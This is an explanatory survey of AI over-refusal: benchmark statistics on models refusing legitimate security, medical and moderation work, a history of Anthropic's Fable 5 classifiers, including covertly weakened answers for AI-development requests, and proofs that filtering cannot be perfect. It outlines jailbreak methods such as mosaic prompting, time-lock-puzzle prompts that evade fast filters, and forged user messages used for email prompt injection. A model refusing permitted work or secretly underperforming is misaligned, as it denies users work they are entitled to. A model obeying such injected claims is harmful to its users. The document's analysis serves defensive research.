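Kimi refused the most overall and barely distinguished hazardous requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's system more than doubled its refusals of harmless work between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. It was already refusing every hazardous request with Opus 4.5, so it could not have caught any more. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models cited safety policy in similar terms, which suggests that a filter around the model produced many of them.

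The ranking depends on what counts as harmful. The requests about hazardous proteins had a plausible research purpose, so a model that answered some of them wasn't necessarily wrong. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests with an explicitly harmful aim. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused those 96% of the time, and using that refusal rate to calculate J would raise its score from 0.132 to 0.922.

### Lost work in security, medicine and sensitive text

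Defenders of computer systems ask about the same things as attackers. In the competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, every request was legitimate, yet the models refused 12.2% of them. The researchers counted vague, generic answers as refusals. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening systems against attack and 34.3% about analysing malware, but none about analysing logs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% overall, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date.

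Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission and 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned permission mainly when a task was sensitive, which could explain some of the gap, but removing the claim and asking again cut the rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be luck, because a second attempt sometimes succeeds anyway. By contrast, the attackers in Cisco Talos's logs usually got help from newer coding assistants after making false claims of permission, which a model can't check.

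Software that guards agents makes similar mistakes. *StepGuard* (2026) examined 307 of its guard's false positives and found that 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools. In *Agent MechSuits* (2026), another guard's false alarms were mostly for reading error logs, listing files and deleting specific files, all of which attackers also do.

*AgentGuard* (2026) measured how such a guard affects coding agents. With the guard, the agents completed 42.0% of the harmless work, down from 49.0%, and refused too much in 19.3% of 300 runs. But the share of runs that succeeded on every criterion rose from 21.7% to 35.0%, because the test included planted hostile steps and the guard helped the agents deal with them. The benefit would be smaller in ordinary use, where such steps are rare, and the agents would still complete less harmless work.

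Refusal rates on medical questions range from zero to over 99%. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 answers to questions about medical evidence. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which covers 610 conversations about mental health, Claude Opus 5 refused ten, Claude Fable 5 refused three, and no other model refused any. Most of Opus 5's refusals were of questions about psychiatric medication and requests that appeared to come from clinicians. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found much higher rates, with Fable 5 refusing between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions on five of eight biomedical benchmarks.

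*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers of a health-care robot. On average, they refused 11.9% of harmless instructions. Models that carried out fewer harmful instructions did not refuse more harmless ones, so their safety didn't come from refusing indiscriminately. The threshold trade-off applies within any one system, but it needn't appear in a comparison of different models.

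People who moderate or translate offensive text need the model to process harmful content. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined requests to rewrite hate speech in inoffensive language. Models refused disproportionately often when the text was about nationality, religion or political ideology, while swear words made little difference. Models could therefore be least helpful to moderators dealing with attacks on religious or national groups, even when the wording is mild.

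### Weakened answers, delay and cost

A model can also fail a legitimate user without refusing. In *RefusalBench*, the models refused 20.0% of requests about harmless proteins. In another 18.0%, they left out important parts or answered a different question, so counting only refusals would miss almost half of the failures.

This can make a defence look better than it is. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) suggests that one rival defence scored well on over-refusal partly because it suppressed some answers instead of refusing, and the test didn't count suppressed answers as refusals.

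A weakened answer may be worse than a refusal if the user can't detect it. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) looks at models that translate and summarise court documents. It separates refusals from added warnings, moral commentary and "sanitized" output, in which the model does the task but omits or softens explicit details. A lawyer can send a refused document to a human translator, but a lawyer who receives a sanitized translation of a victim's statement and can't read the original may not realise that evidence is missing.

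In mental-health support, even a polite change of subject can amount to a refusal. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of users and mental-health professionals, therefore counts replies that redirect the conversation as well as outright refusals.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards on agents that carry out physical tasks. One agent completed 61.87% of its safe tasks without a guard and 45.15% with a guard that wrongly blocked 26.76% of harmless instructions. Giving that guard a camera image lowered its false positives to 18.12% and raised completion to 50.67%, but the guard also let more attacks through. Another guard, RoboSafe, made tasks take about 20 times as long. That delay could make a robot working near people useless even if the guard never blocked a harmless instruction.

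The operator also pays for the computing power to check every request, including the great majority that are harmless. Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs in early 2025, but the company estimates that its later design adds about 1%.

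## Claude Fable 5: a wide safety margin in public use

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with safety classifiers that it had deliberately set to block many harmless requests. Over the next three months it tightened them once and loosened them twice, while users complained about lost work and the US government worried about a jailbreak. Anthropic publicly explained most of these changes and published some figures, so outsiders can follow how it weighed missed attacks against over-blocking.

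### What the margin is for

Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. At launch, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work, and gave everyone else Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards.

A safety margin is a band of probably harmless requests that the operator deliberately sets a classifier to block. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Classifiers make most of their mistakes near the threshold, so a small misjudgement would let a harmful request through if the threshold sat at the edge of what is harmful. Setting it well inside the harmless range means that a request let through by such a mistake is usually harmless. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5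 much larger than in any earlier launch, and expected it to frustrate users.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | block everything |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits | block, until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
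| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | allow |

Penetration testers look for weaknesses in a client's system by attacking it with permission. Anthropic can classify finding vulnerabilities as high or low risk, depending on whether other widely available models could find the same ones, so its classification changes as competitors' models improve.

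The margin also affects how much damage a jailbreak does. Anthropic distinguishes three grades of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets an answer the classifier should have blocked, but only to a request in the safety margin or, sometimes, to an ambiguous one just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Many jailbreaks move a request only slightly past the classifier, so with a wide margin more of them are minor.

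On 30 June Anthropic judged that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then was minor. This is partly because its classifier blocks many harmless requests, so a jailbreak may only unblock something harmless. Blocking so widely also makes the word "jailbreak" ambiguous. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after launch, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

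### Launch and fallback

At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. Using the broad classifier meant biologists had to wait, but programmers, lawyers and other users could start using the model immediately.

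When a classifier flagged a request, the system told the user and passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions.

A fallback is easier on users than a refusal, because a user whose request is wrongly flagged still gets an answer from the other model. The fallback also limits what an attacker can gain. Anthropic found that the later Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on tests of cyber-attack skills, because the classifiers consistently flagged those tasks. It concluded that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help with such tasks than Opus 4.8 does.

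Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards still make it perform worse than Mythos 5.1 on hard tasks, although the two are the same model. Terminal-Bench tests how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on this test, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

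Users can also trigger a fallback without typing anything sensitive. The classifiers check everything the model reads, which according to Anthropic includes files, search results and the assistant's memory of earlier conversations. A programmer who asks for a summary of a folder may be switched from the stronger model to the fallback because the folder contains one security report. The coding tests of prompt injection suggested that the fallback model may also be easier for an outsider to hijack.

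The classifiers, rather than the model's own refusals, probably cause most of the over-blocking. With the classifiers switched off, Anthropic tested Fable 5 on sensitive but harmless questions in 16 policy areas. The model refused 0.01% of them when developers called it directly and 0.59% on Claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

In the complete product, however, harmless requests set off the safeguards and sessions stopped in the middle of a task, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*. One observer joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" for launch.

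### Limits that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also had safeguards that took effect without notifying the user. In the model's 319-page system card, Anthropic disclosed that it limited Fable 5's help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large language models. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but less well than it could. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage, which lists three methods: changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

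Anthropic said it did this because recent models can speed up the development of new ones. Its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that technical limits would keep it from helping the companies most willing to break those terms.

AI researchers protested within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) collected objections from both Anthropic's critics and people who usually support it on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others, which would increase the company's power without stopping the frontier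 from advancing.

Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the visible filters frustrating in Interconnects but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them and was being consistent. He considered the hidden limits the damaging part.

Hiding a safeguard denies attackers the feedback they use to find its boundary, but it also keeps honest users from noticing that their answers have been weakened. That leaves them no reason to reword the request, use another model or report the mistake, as they could after a visible fallback. Without those reports, over-blocking is almost impossible to measure from outside, and only Anthropic could have checked the 0.03% figure.

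Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after launch. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and told Goldman that it would make these safeguards visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Anthropic recorded the change in a revised system card on 11 June. It changed only whether users would know about the restriction, and its classifiers still cover AI development.

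### Amazon's report and the export order

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to them, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Anthropic's account only outlines the government's concern, but alarm would have been understandable. The case for releasing the model rested on its safeguards, because the version without them was exceptionally good at attacking software. Officials also had no agreed way to tell a trivial bypass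 from the first sign of a serious one, as Anthropic acknowledged.

Anthropic replied that the technique gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also write the demonstration, even the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic called the work routine defensive security that Fable 5 had blocked only as a precaution.

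Reproducing the reported results on weaker models is good evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained. It is less informative about what someone else might have obtained with the same technique, because it doesn't test how Fable 5 would have done on harder targets. Anthropic states, however, that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. It also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's agreement would be important support, but this is Anthropic's account of it.

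The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish how many more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had found the model too restrictive even before the ban.

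If Anthropic was right about the Amazon report, the new classifier did little to prevent attacks, because it blocked work that weaker models would do for anyone. It also produced more false positives for programmers. Its main benefit was probably that it helped restore access to the model. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic had both made its argument and added the classifier, so it is unclear from the outcome which mattered more.

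In July, many users thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking company took a day to find that the model was the same but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute over Amazon's finding was partly about how serious it was, and Anthropic responded by drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. The proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, for findings of no concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

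| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | weaker public models can do the same | it speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | how many attack tasks it works on | one vulnerability | many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | how much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | skilled prompting and many retries | works on the first or second try |
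| Discoverability | how easily an attacker could obtain the technique | months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills, the first in hacking and the second in using language models. For example, a jailbreak might help a hacking expert a great deal but take weeks of careful prompting to reproduce.

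The four scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have scored highly. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

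By this rule, Amazon's finding would probably be CJS-0 if Anthropic's account of it is correct. Anthropic therefore has an interest in a scale that puts so much weight on capability gain. The criterion is still sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because blocking something attackers can easily get elsewhere achieves little. It is less suitable for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because the same jailbreak scores lower as the strongest public models improve, even though attackers can do more than before.

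Anthropic published the scale in July as an early draft, asked for criticism, and set up a programme on HackerOne where researchers can report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. By September it was using the four criteria in its own system card, where it still called them "our jailbreak severity framework". The scale covers only cybersecurity, so it would not help grade a jailbreak that gave access to Fable 5's knowledge of biology.

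### Fewer blocks on biology and security work

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a retrained version. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe many harmless uses in detail and had consulted experts inside and outside the company. In Anthropic's tests across its products, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results and symptoms, teach biology and help healthcare professionals with more clinical questions.

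Unless the new classifier misses many dangerous requests, the reduction means that at least 85% of the original classifier's fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic was willing to answer two months later.

Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, now to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. It said safe work is hard to separate from dangerous work in this field, since making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. But its assessments had found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not get anywhere else. Anthropic therefore had a much stronger reason for caution than in the Amazon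 case, where weaker models could do the same work.

The cybersecurity safeguards changed with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* reports 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives, and Digital Pakistan gives the same figure per session. Fable 5.1 also lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, but it still blocks looking for them in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches its users. Defenders usually have the source code of the systems they maintain, while attackers often have only the compiled program.

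Some of the improvement therefore came from a change of policy rather than a more accurate classifier. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 on purely defensive work that a language model had selected from real traffic to older Claude models. Fable 5.1 blocked much less of this work than Fable 5 had, but more than Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5 did. Because Fable 5.1 is more capable of attacks, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for it than for Opus 5.

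Neither percentage shows how often Fable blocks a harmless request. Anthropic did not give the starting rate alongside the 60% reduction, which could mean a fall from ten false positives per hundred sessions to four, or from one to 0.4. The 85% figure covers all biology fallbacks, including justified ones, while the 60% figure covers only mistakes.

### Whether robustness held up

A cut in false positives means more when it comes with evidence about attacks, and Anthropic's announcements differ in how much of each they provide:

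| Change in 2026 | Effect on harmless requests | Evidence on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July, new cybersecurity classifier | more false positives in coding, no figure | blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time |
| 7 August, new biology classifier | about 85% fewer biology fallbacks | no figure |
| 1 September, Fable 5.1 | 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives | internal test and three outside testers |

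The evidence is thinnest for biology, where Anthropic believes a mistake could be catastrophic. Anthropic says only that it checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use biology research. FAR.AI's test included biological weapons and found that none of 1,500 attacks on Fable 5 was universal, but it took place in July, before the change.

The September evidence is much better. In an internal test, a model without safety training attacked Fable 5.1 up to 400 times per task, and it could see which requests the safeguards blocked and try again. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 "comparably robust" to Fable 5. Of the outside testers, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, its testers produced an exploit by combining harmless-looking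 help from Fable 5.1 with a weaker model's work. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones.

These results suggest that Anthropic reduced over-blocking in cybersecurity without making serious attacks noticeably easier. They don't show that every earlier protection remains, because the definition of a successful attack changed along with the policy. Gray Swan's attacker also got Fable 5.1 to identify known vulnerabilities in code and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic did not count this as a failure because its rules now permit it. Amazon's researchers had obtained similar results in June. If they were working from source code, much of what they reported before the model went offline would have been allowed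 three months later.

Anthropic also reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The company's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to use on a model that gives attackers a lot of help. The assurance is limited because a universal jailbreak that took experts months to develop might not qualify.

### Fable 5.2

Anthropic kept the same arrangement for the current version, released on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one model in two forms, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public one. Organisations in those fields can apply for verified access to Mythos.

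Anthropic tells users on its help pages that Fable 5.2 can assist with routine cybersecurity tasks but that they should expect high fallback rates. A large fraction of dual-use biology requests still go to an Opus model, and Anthropic still advises against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development. Fable will now usually answer someone who wants help understanding a blood test, but a chemist designing a drug will often get an answer from the weaker Opus model. Anthropic blocks some other requests without a fallback, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

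## Proofs that filtering cannot be perfect, and what they assume

Better engineering has reduced both missed attacks and over-blocking, but no defence has eliminated both. Four theoretical studies examine whether any defence could, and each finds a conflict between complete safety and usefulness, under assumptions that real systems don't always meet. The proofs also don't measure how hard the remaining attacks are to find, so a system that costs $58 to jailbreak and one that costs more than $14,000 count as equally imperfect.

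### Disguised meaning and divided tasks

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish filters that look for particular strings, such as banned words, from filters that judge meaning, for example by checking whether a text explains how to commit tax fraud. They give two arguments against filters that judge meaning and a third that applies to almost any filter.

The first argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. It proves that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Whether a program is malware depends on its behaviour, so no filter can correctly judge every program that a model might write. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues concede, it doesn't strictly apply to real computers.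 It also allows for a cautious filter that blocks every program it can't show to be harmless. Such a filter would miss no malware, but it would block a great deal of legitimate code.

The second argument also covers replies of limited length. Suppose a user and a model share a private code. Glukhov and colleagues require a filter that blocks a text to also block any encoded version that the user can decode. For any innocent sentence, some code turns a forbidden text into that sentence. A filter that receives only the reply, and no information about which codes the user knows, would therefore have to block everything or allow everything.

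This requirement is very strict, because it treats any sentence that could be in code as if it is in code. The model also has to learn the code from somewhere, usually the user's request. Glukhov and colleagues accept that this proof doesn't cover systems that examine the request and reply together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. They also leave out methods that read the model's internal activity, though they doubt these could offer guarantees.

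Their third argument concerns "mosaic prompting", in which users assemble something harmful from permitted parts, as some attackers in Cisco Talos's logs did. Even if a filter permitted only two different replies, a user could let one stand for 0 and the other for 1, and extract a forbidden text one bit at a time.

A text of 2,000 characters, at eight bits per character, would take 16,000 requests, which a provider that reviews whole accounts could easily notice. Someone who asks for a few ordinary pieces of code is much harder to catch, but has to know how the pieces fit together or get the model to explain this. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that better classifiers won't solve the problem, and that providers should also control access and monitor users.

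### Filters weaker than the model

A filter may miss a hidden request because uncovering it would take too much computing. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for input filters that run much faster than the model they protect. For some models, an attacker can produce harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from innocent ones.

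The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The maker chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, and multiplies them to get n. The maker then publishes n and a random number r. The solution is

s = r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows only n and r has to square r, square the result, and so on, t times. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors don't help. The maker, who knows p and q, can replace the enormous exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1) and get the same answer. If t is a million and n is 2,048 bits long, the solver needs a million squarings, while the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications.

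The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, and hides both the puzzle and the encrypted request in ordinary text. Language models use random numbers to choose among likely next words, so the attacker can make the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random numbers and use them to generate an innocent-looking prompt. The target model recovers those numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter that runs faster than the model can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one, because it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

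The theorem assumes that nobody can find a shortcut for the repeated squaring, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. It also assumes that innocent prompts vary enough to hide a puzzle in. The most important limitation is that the researchers built the target model specially to find and solve the puzzles. The theorem doesn't show that any given, honestly trained model can be jailbroken, as Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Greg Gluch, one of the researchers.

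Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further, saying that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. The theorem rules out a fast filter that works for every possible model, but it doesn't show that every model with a fast filter has a hole.

In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the published version of the study, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) defend the use of a special model. They argue that an outside body may have to filter a model without access to its internals, so the filter must work whatever those internals are. This is a good reason for a regulator not to rely on external filters alone. A company that trains both the model and the filter has an easier task, because its filter only has to work with that model.

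The published version also tests existing filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. About 34% got past Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter filter, and simple encodings raised this to 66–88%. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers in a follow-up study got disguised requests past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. These results confirm that a small filter can miss requests that a larger model can interpret. But a better filter can be trained to decode simple encodings, unlike time-lock puzzles, which no fast filter could solve.

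Ball and colleagues' theorem covers only filters that can't see inside the model, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that companies must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. Anthropic's probes can see inside the model, and they need little extra computing because they reuse the model's own computation. If a model has to decode a hidden request before obeying it, a probe might detect the decoded request without repeating the work. This might fail in practice, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

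A second theorem concerns output filters, including ones with more computing power than the model. It assumes that the harm becomes apparent only through a process in the outside world that takes longer than the filter can run. Ball and colleagues' example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. They acknowledge that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Unlike the private-code argument of Glukhov and colleagues, this proof doesn't require the user and model to share a secret, since anyone with enough time can solve the puzzle.

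In the 2025 version, Ball and colleagues also drew the broader conclusion that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. They used this to criticise a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others to have a trustworthy "Scientist AI", which doesn't pursue goals of its own, check the actions of a more powerful agent. They argued that a weaker checker could miss attacks, and that an equally capable one would leave little reason to use the untrusted agent. Bengio and colleagues had already accepted that the checker must be as capable as the agent. The published version omits the claim about judgment from its title and abstract.

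Marinov and Fitzgerald also describe a more encouraging result from 2020 for classifiers that may answer "I don't know". The method abstains on a new input if it finds two rules that fit all the training examples but disagree about that input. With enough training data, it rarely abstains on ordinary inputs and rarely gives a wrong answer on hostile ones. But this requires the correct rule to belong to a known and sufficiently simple family, and it is unclear whether any rule for recognising harmful prompts does. Abstentions are also rare only on average, over inputs like the training examples, so people with unusual but legitimate requests could still be refused regularly.

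### Defences that rewrite prompts

Some defences rewrite a dangerous prompt before the model sees it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that such a wrapper can't have all three of these properties:

- continuity: similar prompts produce similar rewrites
- utility preservation: safe prompts pass through unchanged
- completeness: every prompt is safe after the wrapper has processed it

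Suppose each prompt is a number between 0 and 1 that is also its danger score, and only scores below 0.5 are safe. The wrapper must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not safe. The general proof requires the space of prompts to be connected, meaning it can't be split into separate pieces with a gap between them. Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with the program Lean, so the remaining question is whether the assumptions fit real defences.

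Filters often don't meet the theorem's assumption of continuity. A wrapper that replaces every prompt scoring 0.5 or more with 0 is complete and leaves all safe prompts alone, but it breaks continuity because it treats prompts on either side of the threshold very differently. Any classifier that blocks text above a threshold also breaks continuity. Bhatt and colleagues exclude such classifiers from the theorem, along with safety training, changes to the model's design, output filters and human review.

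Even for a continuous wrapper, the basic theorem guarantees only that some prompt remains exactly at the threshold. The researchers call the theorem "true but harmless" if the model responds to that prompt with a polite refusal. Under a stronger version, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe, but only where danger rises steeply compared with how much the wrapper can reduce it.

Bhatt and colleagues tested this on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour, in which 66 of 82 cells were unsafe. A smooth wrapper designed to meet the theorem's conditions left most cells unsafe, including all three that the theorem predicted. A discontinuous wrapper that could move each prompt up to eight cells left no cells unsafe. Both wrappers moved points on the map and didn't rewrite text, so the test shows little about how real defences perform.

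Real prompts consist of separate tokens, so it is doubtful that continuity applies to them. Bhatt and colleagues therefore prove a version for finite sets of prompts. There, a wrapper can be complete and leave every safe prompt unchanged, but only if it turns at least two different prompts into the same one. Blocking does this by giving many harmful requests the same refusal. The model loses information about the original request, but the provider can record that request first, and legitimate users lose nothing. The trilemma therefore doesn't explain why real filters block harmless requests.

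### Claims that an agent can't check

An email asks an agent to arrange a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. If this is true, the agent should help, but if it is false, the email may be an attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that the usual approach of separating instructions from data does not address this problem. A defence that makes the agent ignore everything in the email also makes it ignore genuine approvals.

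Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it is shared. They extend this to an agent's actions. An attacker can lie about any of these details, and choose a lie that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

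The proof compares an honest request with an attack that looks exactly the same to the agent. If the agent acts on what it sees with probability p, then

chance of carrying out the attack + chance of blocking the honest request = p + (1 − p) = 1

If nothing in an agent's input distinguishes fraudulent refund requests from honest ones, an agent that grants 90% of these requests will grant 90% of the fraudulent ones and block 10% of the honest ones. Unlike the theorems about filters and wrappers, this result also applies to the model itself, because training cannot help it tell apart cases that have the same input.

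The agent can avoid the trade-off by getting more information, for example by checking the company's records, verifying a cryptographic signature or asking the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge they haven't proved that indistinguishable cases exist in every deployment. They expect such cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision, because attackers can keep inventing new contexts and each kind of check covers only some of them.

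Their experiments confirm that false context can be very effective. They gave Meta's Prompt Guard and its successor 8,400 emails, half of which falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to act. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5. In another test, an attacking model wrote emails to make Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a message that the user hadn't authorised. With up to 45 attempts per scenario, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails that it hadn't refined. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user.

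The agent in that test had instructions not to ask the user before sending, which removed one of the best checks. It also had access to the sending tool even though the user had asked only for something like a summary. A task policy that withheld the tool would have stopped all of these attacks without affecting the summary. Such a policy would help less if the user had asked for replies to routine emails, because the agent would then need the tool.

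Clearer instructions can reduce unauthorised actions without making the agent much less useful. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian created 100 email threads, each combining an authorised task with a request for an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.4 sent the outside message in 34% of cases, but never did so when the user had said such messages needed approval. The same rule reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%. Both models still completed nearly all the authorised tasks.

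Examples of what the user normally allows also helped. After seeing earlier legitimate requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 7.0% of requests that went beyond its authority, down from 29.9%. The models tested still carried out at least 93% of authorised requests. Neither experiment included an attacker trying to deceive the agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who can influence the early requests could teach the agent to accept harmful ones later.

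## Ways to block fewer legitimate users

When honest and dishonest requests look identical, a provider can't block fewer honest ones without letting through more dishonest ones. But it can change what the model gives to people it is unsure about, or find out more about who is asking. Many other refusals are mistakes. The request differs from a harmful one, but the model has learned the wrong difference. Anthropic has reduced such mistakes in its classifiers by rewriting their rules and by having a larger classifier check what a smaller one flags. Other methods change the model's training or use information that no single message contains.

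### Answering the safe part of a request

Refusal training teaches a model either to comply or to decline, so a small change in wording can determine which it does. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave the company's o3 model two requests for the same details of a circuit that sets off fireworks material from a distance. The model fully answered the request that read like an engineering problem but refused the blunter one. Since both requests were for the same information, at least one of the responses must have been wrong.

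Safe-completion training judges the reply instead of the request. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. The model then practises by reinforcement learning, in which training favours the replies that earn a higher reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

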